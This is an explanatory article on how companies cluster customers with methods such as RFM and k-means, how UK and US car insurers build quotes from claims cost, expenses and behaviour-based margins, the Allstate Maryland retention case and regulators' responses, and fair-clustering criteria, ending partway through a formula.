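# Personalised offers and car-insurance quotes based on customer clustering: who gets worse terms and how regulators have responded

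## How companies group customers and set prices for each group

Customer segmentation means dividing customers into groups and treating each group differently. A supermarket might send one group coupons for nappies and another coupons for wine. A broadband company might keep its cheapest contract for the people it expects to leave. Car insurers also sort their customers. They estimate what each driver will cost them in claims, and some have also adjusted the profit in a quote based on how the driver is likely to react to the price. Economists, regulators and consumer groups disagree about who gets worse terms as a result and when a customer has a fair complaint.

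Outside suppliers do much of this work. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered eight of them to describe their products. *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study: Research Summaries* (FTC, 2025) sets out early staff findings based on documents from six of them, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. Those six had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothes shops and car rental firms. The staff distinguish tools that generate prices from tools that divide consumers into segments, though a client may combine the two. Some of the suppliers disputed that their products set individual prices.

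### Grouping shoppers by what they buy

RFM is an old and still common way to segment a shop's customers by how recently they bought something (recency), how often they buy (frequency) and how much they spend (monetary value). Its original form uses no machine learning. As *Topology-based Clusterwise Regression for User Segmentation and Demand Forecasting* (2020) describes it, the company ranks its customers by recency, divides the ranking into five equal groups and scores them from 5 for the most recent to 1 for the least recent. It does the same for frequency and spending. Someone who shopped yesterday, comes in every week and spends very little might score 552. The company then decides which of the 125 possible scores qualify for a voucher.

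Cutting at equal fifths is arbitrary, since two nearly identical customers can fall on either side of a cut while very different ones share a fifth. Clustering instead finds groups of similar records without anyone defining the groups in advance. *An Exploration of Clustering Algorithms for Customer Segmentation* (John, Shobayo and Ogunleye, 2024) compared five clustering methods using the three RFM measures. It calculated these from a British online retailer's 541,909 sales records, after removing those with no customer number or a negative quantity. Combining RFM with clustering remains popular, which *An Analytical Multiple Criteria Framework for Temporal and Dynamic Business-to-Business Customer Segmentation* (2026) attributes partly to how easily users can understand the results. It also notes that RFM can favour recent customers and chance purchases over steady custom across many years.

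### The k-means method

K-means is a common clustering method that assigns each record to the nearest of k group averages. The analyst chooses k, the number of groups, and a computer then searches for a division that makes the following total small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

$x_i$ is the list of numbers that describes customer $i$, $C_j$ is group $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the average of the customers in that group. The double bars mean straight-line distance. The formula adds up the squared distances between each customer and the average of their own group. Because the distances are squared, one customer far from the average adds more to the total than several who are slightly off it.

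The computer begins with k provisional averages, often the values of k customers picked at random, and then repeats two steps.

1. Assign every customer to the nearest average.
2. Recalculate each group's average from the customers now in it.

Moving a customer to a group with a nearer average reduces the total squared distance between customers and their group averages. Recalculating the averages can't increase that total, because a group's mean is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to its members. The process stops when no customer changes group in a round.

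Suppose a company knows how many minutes each of nine customers spent comparing prices before buying: 0, 10, 10, 20, 38, 42, 60, 70 and 80. It wants to divide them into two groups, and the provisional group averages happen to be 0 and 10 minutes.

| Round | Averages at the start | Lower group | Upper group | New averages | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 10, 10, 20, 38, 42, 60, 70, 80 | 0 and 41.25 | 5,095.5 |
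| 2 | 0 and 41.25 | 0, 10, 10, 20 | 38, 42, 60, 70, 80 | 10 and 58 | 1,488 |
| 3 | 10 and 58 | 0, 10, 10, 20 | 38, 42, 60, 70, 80 | 10 and 58 | 1,488 |

In the second round, the customer at 20 minutes narrowly switches groups, because 20 is 20 minutes from the new group's average and 21.25 from the old one's. By the third round, the averages are 10 and 58 minutes, and the halfway point between them is 34. Every customer is already in the group with the nearer average, so the process stops.

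That result is stable, but other starting averages can lead to different stable results. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (van Rijn, Weber and Merz, 2026), which groups life-insurance risks, therefore runs k-means from 100 random starting points and keeps the division with the smallest total.

### What the analyst decides beforehand

The groups a clustering algorithm produces depend on decisions people make, starting with which facts about customers to include (analysts call these facts features). *Customer Clustering in the Health Insurance Industry* (Zaqueu, 2019) describes an internship project at a Portuguese health insurer with more than 200,000 individual customers. The raw data had over 800 attributes per person, covering claims, premiums, family members on the policy, calls to the service line and answers to satisfaction surveys. Zaqueu cut these to about 70, merged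 many of those into combined factors, and ran k-means on 7 original variables and 17 factors. A different selection could well have produced different groups.

The groups also depend on the units used for each feature. Suppose the company with nine customers adds yearly spending to its data, and two people differ by 30 minutes of comparison time and £300 of spending. Squared, the gap in time contributes 900 to their distance and the gap in spending contributes 90,000, so the groups will follow spending almost entirely. If the company records time in seconds instead, the same half hour contributes 3.24 million and spending hardly matters. The usual remedy, which Zaqueu also applied, is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. This removes the effect of units, but it also gives one standard deviation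 of comparison time exactly the same weight as one standard deviation of spending, for no particular reason.

The number of groups is harder still to choose, because the sum of squares can't settle it: the total keeps falling as groups are added. With all nine customers in one group, it is 6,608. It falls to 1,488 with two groups and to 408 with three, whose averages are 10, 40 and 70. It reaches zero when every distinct value has its own group. Analysts therefore use other statistics, which measure how compact and far apart the groups are. *Clustering performance analysis using a new correlation-based cluster validity index* (2021) tested eleven of them on RFM data for 4,472 customers of an online shop. Two groups scored best on most of them. The paper nonetheless recommends keeping several options open, arguing that such data has no true number of groups and that an experienced analyst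 has to judge.

At the Portuguese insurer, eleven groups scored best on the statistic. Managers thought the smallest, with 0.59% of customers, was too small to be useful and had it merged into the nearest group, which left ten. Zaqueu thought twenty would have been too many to act on. These are sensible reasons for a marketing department, but they show that segments can reflect managers' judgement even when a company presents them as something it discovered in the data.

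### From a group to a price

The k-means run above puts four customers who compare prices for about 10 minutes in one group and five who compare them for about an hour in the other. It doesn't set a price for either group, and the company could use the same groups for quite different pricing policies.

If the usual price is £100, the company could send a £10 voucher to the five who shop around, because they are the most likely to buy elsewhere. Or it could keep their price at £100 and charge the other four £110, because those four are unlikely to notice. Both policies leave the same £10 gap between the same people, though the first looks generous and the second looks like a penalty. The company could also do the reverse and reward the four for their custom, or charge everyone £100 and send the two groups different emails. A person chooses among these policies or hands the choice to a second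 piece of software with a goal such as higher profit.

FTC staff describe a hypothetical pharmacy that follows the first policy. It infers that its regular customers will buy their over-the-counter medicines anyway, so it leaves them out of a special promotion and sends discount codes to occasional buyers who seem to be drifting away. Similarly, *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) sorts online shoppers by RFM and suggests discounts to win back the inactive "Lost" segment. In both cases, loyal customers pay more even though nobody set out to overcharge them.

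Zaqueu's insurer planned to use its ten groups first for marketing, such as campaigns to attract and keep customers, with finer pricing as a possible later use. When clusters are used in pricing, the price is calculated separately. Van Rijn and colleagues study group life insurance, in which one policy covers many employees. They cluster sectors of the economy by how their past death claims compared with expectations and rank the clusters from best to worst. They then use each cluster's claims history to compute the factor that raises or lowers the premium.

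### Models that predict a known outcome

Much of what companies call segmentation is partly or entirely prediction rather than clustering. For example, a company that knows which customers left after an earlier price rise can train a model on those records to estimate how likely each current customer is to leave if the price goes up again. Analysts can check these predictions against what customers actually did, but they have no correct grouping to check clusters against. John and colleagues judged their clusters by the silhouette score, which measures how much closer customers are to their own group than to the next one. Their best method reached 0.80 out of a possible 1, which indicates well-separated groups but not how the customers in them would respond to a discount.

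The measures used to evaluate results often show which method a company or researcher is using. *Latent Customer Segmentation and Value-Based Recommendation Leveraging a Two-Stage Model* (2026) has "segmentation" in its title, but it reports precision (the share of customers a model picks out who belong to the target class) and recall (the share of that class the model picks out). Both make sense only when the analyst has true answers for comparison. The paper treats RFM groups mainly as an older method to improve on, and argues that a shop's most active customers are not the best audience for a campaign.

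Many systems combine the two. The 2025 paper on online shoppers uses a model that predicts who will leave, an estimate of when, and RFM segments that determine what to send them. Zaqueu started with clustering. Some members of the finished clusters "did not make business sense", so the project turned the clusters into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and adjusted its rules by hand. The insurer would then use these edited rules, not k-means, to assign new customers to segments.

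Prediction suits an insurer that quotes to individuals better than clustering does. Van Rijn and colleagues write that regression, which estimates an outcome directly from a person's characteristics, works for individual policies. They use clustering because they need to rate whole sectors of very unequal size. Car insurers' pricing models are mostly predictive. So a driver who suspects that an algorithm has "put me in a group" may be right that the quote draws on data about similar drivers, but wrong to think the insurer used clustering to set it.

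### Cost and willingness to pay

Companies charge people different amounts for two reasons. One is that some customers cost more to serve, and setting prices by each customer's expected cost is called risk-based pricing. If an insurer expects £300 of claims from one driver and £500 from another, and adds £100 to each for expenses and profit, it quotes them £400 and £600. The £200 difference in price comes entirely from the difference in expected claims.

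The other reason is willingness to pay, the highest price a customer would accept. Suppose two drivers each have expected claims of £400. The insurer quotes £480 to the one who compares a dozen websites and £560 to the one who has renewed without complaint for six years. The £80 gap is profit. Economists call this price discrimination, a term that does not imply anything illegal. *The regulation of personalised pricing in the digital era* (Bourreau and de Streel, 2018) defines it as charging different prices for the same or similar products when the difference does not reflect a difference in cost.

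The distinction between pricing by risk and pricing by a customer's likely reaction to a price is clear in principle but harder to apply to data, because the same fact can bear on both. The time a customer spends comparing prices seems to indicate how they will react to a price. But people who compare carefully may also drive carefully, in which case an insurer could defend the same variable as a measure of risk. An outsider who sees only the quotes cannot tell how the insurer used it. They would also need each customer's expected cost, which usually only the insurer has.

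Personalised pricing means charging customers different prices for the same product based on data about them. Some definitions cover only prices that vary with willingness to pay. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Discussion on Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, from a 2018 meeting, uses this narrower definition, as does a policy the FTC proposed in August 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy* quotes the policy as covering prices set by "the amount that a company believes an individual consumer is willing to spend". Under such a definition, a purely risk-based insurance quote is not personalised pricing, however much personal data went into it. A price that depended on how long customers spent comparing quotes very likely would be, since Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing*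 (2026) lists the likelihood of comparison shopping among the inferences the proposal covers.

A personalised price need not be unique to one person. *Personalized Pricing* (2025) observes that academics often use the term for offers made to small clusters of consumers to match their predicted willingness to pay. There is less agreement about vouchers. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) includes individual discounts and coupons in the practice, but New York City's council exempted "bona fide discounts and rewards" from the ban it passed in November 2026, as Smalley reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). The council's measure also uses a more critical term, "surveillance pricing". According to Alston & Bird (2026), the FTC used that term under its previous leadership, but its present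 chair, Andrew Ferguson, has criticised it.

### Protected traits and proxies

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, where the law restricts treating people differently because of it. Which other traits are protected, and for which products, varies by country.

A proxy is a permitted piece of data that partly stands in for a protected trait. For example, in one of the FTC staff's hypothetical cases, a bank's website shows different credit cards to a visitor in the United States whose browser is set to Spanish, although the staff do not use the word "proxy" in this sense. Many Hispanic Americans browse in English, and some people who browse in Spanish are tourists, but language and ethnicity overlap enough that a bank that treats customers differently by language will tend to treat them differently by ethnicity too.

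A company can produce the same effect unintentionally and without holding any data on ethnicity. Suppose it records only how many minutes each of the nine customers spends comparing prices. Four of the customers are Hispanic, and three of those four are in the group that spends about 10 minutes. If the company adds £10 to that group's price, the increase applies to three of the four Hispanic customers and one of the other five.

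## How a car insurer turns customer data into a quote

Before tax, a car-insurance quote has three parts: the claims the insurer expects to pay, its expenses, and its margin, which is the amount it charges above or below those costs. This breakdown comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers in the UK. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), an interim report on home and car insurance, used five years of policy records from 24 insurers and brokers, including nearly 4 million car policies. Firms typically used one set of models to estimate what a customer would cost and another to choose the margin.

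### Expected claims cost

Most drivers go years without a claim, so a driver's own record is a poor guide to what they will cost the insurer. The French records used in *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) contain 676,782 car liability policies and 35,976 claims, about one claim for every ten years of cover. An insurer therefore pools the records of many drivers and looks for characteristics associated with more frequent or more expensive claims.

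It usually estimates two quantities separately. Claim frequency is the number of claims per year of cover, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Wijker (2024), in *Cluster-Driven Risk Classification*, a master's thesis written at the Dutch insurer Achmea, multiplies them:

$$\text{expected claims cost} = \text{expected frequency} \times \text{expected severity}$$

This works if claim frequency and severity are independent, so that people who claim more often don't also tend to make larger or smaller claims. Analysts can then fit a different distribution to each. They generally model frequency with the Poisson distribution, which suits counts of rare events, and severity with the Gamma, which suits positive amounts with a few very large ones.

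The standard model for frequency is a generalised linear model, or GLM:

$$\ln(\mu_i) = \ln(E_i) + \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the expected number of claims on policy $i$, $E_i$ is the length of cover in years, and the $x$ values describe the driver, the car and the area. A computer chooses the $\beta$ values that best fit past claims. Because the left-hand side is a logarithm, effects added in the formula multiply the claim rate. In an invented example, the base rate is 0.10 claims a year, and the model multiplies it by 1.6 because the driver is 22, by 1.25 because he lives in a city and by 0.8 because his engine is small. That makes 0.16 claims a year, and at £2,500 a claim his expected claims cost is £400.

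In this model, being 22 raises the rate by 60% whatever the car. Young drivers in powerful cars may be riskier than the two separate multipliers imply, and the model won't account for this unless an actuary adds a term for the combination. Clustering is one way to look for such combinations.

### Grouping postcodes and vehicles

Many postcodes and car models have too few claims for an insurer to price each one separately, so it groups them into rating classes, and the pricing model treats all members of a class alike. Achmea's model for company vehicles used the province as a risk factor, so it treated Amsterdam like Egmond, a village in the same province with a very different claim rate. The model also left out facts that had no clear effect on their own, such as the share of company cars in a postcode, though they might matter in combination with others.

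Wijker clustered postcodes using geographical data and number plates using vehicle data, then added the clusters to the GLM as risk factors. Wijker tried two clustering methods. One is a variant of k-means that uses a group's most common value for data that can't be averaged, such as car brands. The other, spectral clustering, links records through chains of close neighbours. Neither method used claim rates to form the groups, because an insurer must also place new customers whose claim rates it doesn't know.

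The spectral clusters improved the model for collision damage to the policyholder's own vehicle, but not the model for damage to other people's vehicles. So a grouping that helps predict one kind of claim may be useless for another, even at the same insurer.

The postcode data initially had 158 columns, including social class and the level of non-Western immigration. Someone had to decide whether these variables should shape the final clusters, and their presence in the starting data doesn't show that they did.

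A small group's claims record can be unreliable. Suppose a cluster of postcodes has 50 policies and ten claims in a year, a rate of 0.20 claims per policy against 0.10 for all customers. The area may be dangerous, or it may have had one bad winter. Van Rijn and colleagues warn that small groups can produce volatile results and that cluster assignments can change drastically as new claims arrive. In their work on group life insurance, they adjust each group's record for its reliability before running k-means clustering. In the postcode example, giving the cluster's own record a weight of 0.2 and the overall rate a weight of 0.8 would lower the cluster's rate to 0.12.

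### Grouping whole customer records

Blier-Wong and Kusmenko also clustered entire policies. They turned each French policy into a short description of the driver's age, area, car and bonus-malus score, a French scale that rises with claims and falls with claim-free years. A language model then converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They took 60,000 policies, compressed each list from 1,024 numbers to 50, and used k-means to sort the policies into ten groups. They then assigned all 600,000 policies in the portfolio to the group with the nearest average and counted the claims.

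The clustering did not use claims, yet the groups' claim rates ranged from 0.080 to 0.153 a year. The groups differed mainly in car brand, car age and type of area. Eight of the ten groups consisted largely of cars from a single category of brands. The group with the lowest claim rate mostly drove older Renaults, Nissans and Citroëns in the countryside. The group with the highest drove nearly new Japanese or Korean cars, about half of them in the Paris region. Both groups had an average driver age of 47 and a median bonus-malus score of 50, the best possible.

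The clusters barely separated customers by driver age or bonus-malus, which is a weakness because both are among the best predictors of claims in this dataset. K-means grouped customers with similar descriptions, and similarity in brand and location counted for more than a bad claims record. The groups also overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of only 0.17. Six of the ten had such similar claim rates that Blier-Wong and Kusmenko advise against treating them as separate price levels. They see the clusters as a possible starting point for rating classes and leave the pricing to a GLM.

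They also tested how that GLM, when given embeddings, reacts to irrelevant text. Adding "Favourite colour: blue" to every description raised the average predicted claim rate by 16.1%, and adding a height of 175 cm raised it by 20.9%. Adding "Race: White" raised it by 14.6% and "Race: Black" by 12.8%. The model seems to have reacted to any unfamiliar line, so the test is not evidence of racial bias. The result is still alarming for anyone who wants to price insurance this way, because a stray field in some customers' records could raise their quotes for no reason.

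After an insurer groups drivers into classes, it has to set a price for each class. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) separates three decisions: who shares a class, how to combine the members' individual risk prices into one, and whether to move money between classes. Suppose two drivers with risk prices of £360 and £440 share a class and each pays £400. The first pays £40 more than their risk price and the second £40 less. If members of one ethnic group are more often the lower-risk drivers in such classes, the group will pay more than its risk on average, even though the insurer treats everyone in a class the same. Making the classes broader can even out their ethnic mix, but the paper proves that beyond a certain point this must push some premiums away from individual risk.

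### Expenses

Expenses include the cost of running the business, selling the policy and administering it. If they come to £80 for the invented 22-year-old, he costs the insurer £480 in total.

Some of an insurer's expenses depend on how the customer bought the policy. Price comparison websites sold 31% of UK car policies at the time of the FCA's 2019 report, and they charge the insurer a fee for each sale. The FCA put the cost of attracting new home and car customers at £2.3 billion a year. A renewal brings no new referral fee, so expenses alone would often make it cheaper than a first-year policy. In 2019, however, renewals were commonly more expensive because insurers took a higher margin on them.

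### How insurers chose the margin

In margin optimisation, insurers set the profit margin on each customer according to how they predict that customer will react to the price. Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied the same margin to all its business. The others varied their margins for goals such as raising profit, gaining customers or losing fewer of them, and most relied on models of customer behaviour. A conversion model estimates how many people will accept a first quote at different prices, and a retention model does the same for renewals. Add-on models predict income from extras such as legal cover and from customers who pay by instalments.

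Suppose two drivers each cost the insurer £480, and $m$ is the margin in pounds. Driver A will renew with probability $0.9 - 0.005m$ and driver B with probability $0.9 - 0.0025m$. Each extra £10 of margin lowers A's chance of renewing by 5 percentage points and B's by 2.5. The expected profit from each driver is the margin multiplied by their chance of renewing.

| Margin | Price | Chance A renews | Expected profit from A | Chance B renews | Expected profit from B |
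|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 | £540 | 60% | £36.00 | 75% | £45.00 |
| £90 | £570 | 45% | £40.50 | 67.5% | £60.75 |
| £120 | £600 | 30% | £36.00 | 60% | £72.00 |
| £180 | £660 | 0% | £0.00 | 45% | £81.00 |
| £210 | £690 | 0% | £0.00 | 37.5% | £78.75 |

The most profitable price is £570 for A and £660 for B. In general, if the chance of renewal is $0.9 - bm$, the most profitable margin is $0.9/(2b)$, so a customer who is half as sensitive to price pays twice the margin. B pays £90 more than A for the same risk and service. If the insurer had to charge both drivers the same, its most profitable price would be £600. A would pay £30 more and B £60 less, and the insurer's expected profit would fall from £121.50 to £108.

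Most firms in the FCA's sample looked further ahead than one year and estimated lifetime value, the present value of the income they expect from a customer, including renewals and add-ons, minus costs. If keeping driver A is worth another £200 in later years, the insurer maximises $(m + 200)(0.9 - 0.005m)$. The best margin is now minus £10, so the insurer quotes A £470, which is less than A costs to insure.

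In 2019, insurers sometimes offered new customers prices below cost. They then raised the margin at renewal to recover the loss, and many kept raising it afterwards. This practice, called price walking, left many loyal customers paying far more than new ones. The FCA has banned it since January 2022.

### What went into the margin models

Firms used from under 50 to over 400 pieces of customer data in their pricing models. Some, such as the policyholder's age, helped to set both the risk price and the margin. Others had no obvious connection with risk, including the customer's browser type and the time of day and month of purchase. Home insurers' data could include where customers shopped and what else they bought. The FCA's list combines home and car insurers, so some items may never have affected a car quote, although most firms told the FCA they priced both products the same way.

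The example of A and B assumes that the insurer knows how each driver will react. Real insurers must estimate this, and the FCA found that they continually tested small price changes to see how sales and renewals responded. Old records alone can mislead them. If an insurer has charged more to the people it expected to stay, its records will show many customers who paid high prices and renewed anyway. A model trained on those records may wrongly predict that high prices don't drive people away.

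Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026), in *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose that the insurer temporarily randomise its prices. For example, it might quote each customer a high price with probability 0.2 and a low one with probability 0.8. To estimate what it would earn per customer by quoting everyone the high price, it multiplies the income from each customer who got that price by five, adds up the results, and divides by the number of customers quoted either price. It can reuse the same records to evaluate any number of other pricing rules, including rules that charge different people different prices.

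A few customers can have a large influence on the method's estimates, which makes them noisy, and much of the paper is about reducing that noise. The paper tests the method on simulated travel-insurance customers, so it isn't evidence of what car insurers do.

### Pricing since the UK ban

Recent accounts of what insurers do are much less detailed than the 2019 report. Under the new rule, as the FCA summarises it, a renewal price must be no higher than the equivalent price for a new customer, so an insurer can no longer charge driver B more for having stayed six years. But the rule doesn't require the insurer to take the same margin from every new customer.

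A consultant named Vaughan told Insurance Times that prices "aren't purely risk led, they're also demand led". She said insurers now attract new customers with cheaper products with poorer service. In January 2026 she complained to CFOtech UK that insurance pricing was still opaque compared with mortgages or energy. Her account is plausible, but it is one person's view and doesn't establish how many insurers still adjust margins or which data they use.

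Margins are thin on average. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) estimates that UK car insurers paid out £1.02 in claims and expenses for every £1 of premium in 2025, and forecasts £1.08 for 2026. Margins can still differ widely between customers, because an insurer can lose money on its policies overall and make a good profit on some drivers. In 2019 the FCA also found that firms made their profits mainly from sources other than premiums, such as add-ons, instalment plans, fees and investments.

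### Allstate's plan for Maryland

Outsiders rarely see how a pricing model affects individual customers. One exception is Allstate, a large US insurer that applied in 2013 to change its car-insurance rates in Maryland. After the state's regulator asked questions, Allstate supplied figures for 92,792 policyholders. The Markup (2020), a US news organisation, analysed them with the consumer group Consumer Reports.

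Allstate had calculated what each customer should pay under a new risk model. Some were paying thousands of dollars more or less than that. Allstate proposed to move each customer only part of the way to the new price, using an adjustment it called Complementary Group Rating. It looked up each adjustment in a 1,101-page table, based on the oldest driver's age and sex, the customer's area and the years spent with a previous insurer. In a similar filing in Wisconsin, the Consumer Federation of America had counted nearly 100,000 "micro-segments".

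The adjustments depended partly on a retention model, whose inputs included customers' current premium, how they paid and how many times they had renewed. Each customer ended up with one of three outcomes.

| Proposed change | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a cut of at most 0.5% | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Rise of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.5% |
| Rise of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 2.0% |

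Nearly all the customers facing a large rise were already paying at least \$1,883.97 for six months and were due an increase of \$381 or more. The Markup describes two 32-year-old men in the same county, one paying \$2,617.42 and the other \$814.48. Both were due a rise of just under 22% under the new risk model, but Allstate proposed 20.0% for the first man and 4.8% for the second.

The Markup called this a "suckers list" of big spenders. The label seems harsh for the first man, since even after the rise he would have paid about \$45 less than Allstate's own estimate of his risk price. Allstate still treated the two men unequally, since the second would have paid about \$140 less than his estimated risk price.

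The complaint is much stronger for customers who were due a cut. They were typically overpaying by \$150.04, and the plan typically offered them a cut of \$1.92. One man was paying \$6,149.75 when his risk price was \$1,795.52, and he would have saved \$5.83. The Markup estimated the withheld discounts at more than \$10.5 million in the first six months. Allstate has defended such plans elsewhere as revenue-neutral overall. If this plan was also revenue-neutral, customers who were due a cut would have been paying for the increases that others avoided.

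Men, drivers aged 41 to 62 and people in postcodes where at least 75% of residents were not white were over-represented among customers with large rises. The Markup had no data on individual ethnicity and could not inspect the retention model. But a very simple decision tree, based mainly on the current premium, the rise or cut due and a few facts about the driver and area, correctly predicted the outcome for 99.69% of the policies in a test sample, so what customers already paid evidently mattered a great deal.

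Allstate said that it wanted to limit disruption to customers and that the analysis was misleading because it had never used the plan. Maryland's regulator had rejected the plan in May 2014, saying it treated customers with similar risks differently. By 2020, Allstate's filings in at least ten other states mentioned retention models, though outsiders couldn't tell whether these worked the same way. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers 1 Billion* (2022) covers a separate dispute in California, which had by then gone to mediation.

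### Where unequal treatment can enter

Two drivers who cost the same can get different terms for reasons that arise at almost every step:

- The insurer may hold the wrong data. Wijker found company vehicles registered at post office boxes, so their geographical data described the area around the box rather than the place where they were parked.
- Drivers in the same rating class pay the same price even when their risks differ, and a class may have an unusual ethnic or age mix because of the postcodes or cars that define it.
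- The insurer may refuse to quote. A few firms in the FCA's sample used data gathered over the years to identify some higher-risk customers and decline to renew their policies.
- A broker may add its own margin to the insurer's price, so customers can face personalised margins even when the insurer charges a uniform one.
- The margin model may count a convenience against the customer. At least one firm charged higher margins to people whose policies renewed automatically.
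- Protections have cut-offs. Some firms stopped optimising margins for customers over a certain age, which does nothing for a customer one year younger.
- Insurers often know little about people on policies they no longer sell. Some raised all these customers' prices by the same percentage every year.
- Some firms gave discounts to customers who rang to complain about their renewal price, with a computer setting the amount partly by lifetime value. None of the renewal letters that the FCA reviewed mentioned that customers could negotiate.
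- Customers who can't afford to pay for the year in one go usually pay more in total, even if their quote is identical.

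## How clustering can treat similar customers differently

K-means can put two nearly identical customers in different groups, and the company may then charge them different prices. The nine customers in the earlier example spent 0, 10, 10, 20, 38, 42, 60, 70 and 80 minutes comparing prices. The two in the middle, at 38 and 42 minutes, don't clearly belong with either end, and the group k-means puts them in can depend on its starting points.

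### Three stable groupings

The earlier run stopped at the first grouping in the table below. K-means can also stop at the other two, because in all three every customer is already in the group with the nearer average. Suppose the company again charges the lower group £110 and the upper group £100.

| Lower group | Upper group | Sum of squares | Price at 38 minutes | Price at 42 minutes | Starting pairs |
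|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 10, 20 | 38, 42, 60, 70, 80 | 1,488 | £100 | £100 | 17 |
| 0, 10, 10, 20, 38, 42 | 60, 70, 80 | 1,608 | £110 | £110 | 13 |
| 0, 10, 10, 20, 38 | 42, 60, 70, 80 | 1,615.2 | £110 | £100 | 5 |

The last column counts the starting pairs that lead to each grouping. If the computer starts with the values of two customers whose times differ, 35 pairs are possible. For example, the customers at 0 and 60 minutes lead to the first grouping, those at 20 and 70 to the second, and those at 10 and 70 to the third.

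In the third grouping, the customer who spent 38 minutes comparing prices pays £10 more than the one who spent 42, and the same as someone who didn't compare prices at all. If the price instead fell evenly from £110 at 0 minutes to £100 at 80, the two customers' prices would differ by 50p.

Van Rijn and colleagues run the clustering many times and keep the best result. Here, that would select the first grouping, and both customers would pay £100. But if each had spent just one minute less (37 and 41 minutes), the second grouping would have the smallest total (1,529.3, against 1,561.2 for the first), and both would pay £110.

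### Cut-offs, outliers and unusual customers

Wherever the boundary between clusters falls, people just either side of it have more in common with each other than with most of their own group. Anderson, Das and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Individual Fairness in Clustering*, illustrate the problem with people who sit where three clusters meet. Few customers are in this position if the clusters are far apart, but a great many could be if the clusters overlap as heavily as those Blier-Wong and Kusmenko found in French car policies.

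One odd record can also move the cut-off for everyone else. Suppose the customer at 80 minutes left the comparison page open over lunch and the company recorded 200. Starting from the averages of 10 and 58, k-means now raises the upper average to 82, so the customers at 38 and 42 move to the lower group. The averages become 20 and 110, and the customer at 60 moves too, followed by the one at 70. The process stops with eight customers in the lower group and one in the upper, and the four who moved pay an extra £10 because of another customer's record.

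*Local Search-based Individually Fair Clustering with Outliers* (Maity, Das and Dasgupta, 2025) describes the same risk for bank loans, where a few customers with abnormal spending or a few data errors could change the loans a bank offers to a whole segment.

Clustering can group customers with unusual habits badly, even when their data contains no errors. Imagine that 10 of a company's 1,000 customers compare prices by telephone. The website records 0 minutes of price comparison for each of them, so k-means puts them with people who never compare. Ten people barely affect that group's average, and the average describes them badly.

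The choice of features and units can also separate similar customers. Unless the company standardises its features, measuring time in seconds instead of minutes can change which customers count as close to each other, and so which offer someone gets.

Deleting a sensitive feature leaves its proxies in the data. Abraham, Deepak P and Sundaram (2019) point out in *Fairness in Clustering with Multiple Sensitive Attributes* that clustering without using gender can still produce clusters made up mostly of one gender.

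### Balanced representation

Research on fair clustering adds a condition to the ordinary search for compact clusters. The most common condition is that each cluster should contain roughly the same mix of social groups as the whole customer base. For two social groups, such as Hispanic customers and everyone else, researchers measure this by balance:

$$\text{balance}=\min_j\ \min\left(\frac{a_j}{b_j},\frac{b_j}{a_j}\right)$$

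Here $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the numbers of people from the two social groups in cluster $j$. A balance of 1 means the two groups have equal numbers in every cluster, and 0 means at least one cluster has nobody from one of the groups.

In the earlier example, four of the nine customers were Hispanic, and three of those four were in the lower cluster. Suppose the Hispanic customers are those at 0, 20 and 60 minutes and one of the two at 10 minutes. The lower cluster then has a balance of 1/3 and the upper one 1/4. The clustering scores the lower of the two, 1/4, compared with 4/5 for all nine customers.

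Swapping the customers at 20 and 38 minutes raises the balance to 2/3. Two of the four Hispanic customers now pay £110 instead of three, and two of the five other customers pay it instead of one. This is an improvement if the aim is to stop the price increase from falling mainly on one ethnic group. But the total squared distance more than doubles, from 1,488 to 3,070.2. The customer at 38 minutes now pays £110 and the one at 20 minutes pays £100, although the company meant to charge more to people who compare less. Anderson and colleagues object more generally that, to balance the clusters, an algorithm may have to assign some people to a distant cluster and separate them from their near neighbours.

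Chierichetti and colleagues published the first fair-clustering algorithm in 2017. It sorted people into small balanced groups and then clustered the groups, but it could handle only one trait with two values. Abraham and colleagues later made it possible to include several traits at once by adding a penalty to the k-means objective for each cluster whose mix of traits differed from the overall mix.

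### Criteria based on distance

Another approach, often called social fairness, ignores the mix in each cluster and compares how well the cluster averages describe each social group. The computer searches for the clustering that makes this quantity smallest:

$$\max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

$n_g$ is the number of people in social group $g$, and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the average of customer $i$'s cluster. The aim is to make the average distance equal across social groups, but the method works by reducing it for the group where it is largest, and a gap may remain.

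In the first grouping of the nine customers, the average squared distance from the cluster average is 51 for the Hispanic customers and 256.8 for the others. By this criterion the grouping treats the Hispanic customers well, although three of the four pay £110. The cluster averages describe them accurately, and the company uses those averages to charge them more.

The next criterion, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2020, protects individuals and needs no data on protected traits. With $n$ customers and $k$ clusters, each customer should have a centre at least as close as the edge of their own neighbourhood of $n/k$ people:

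$$\min_j \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert \le \delta_i$$

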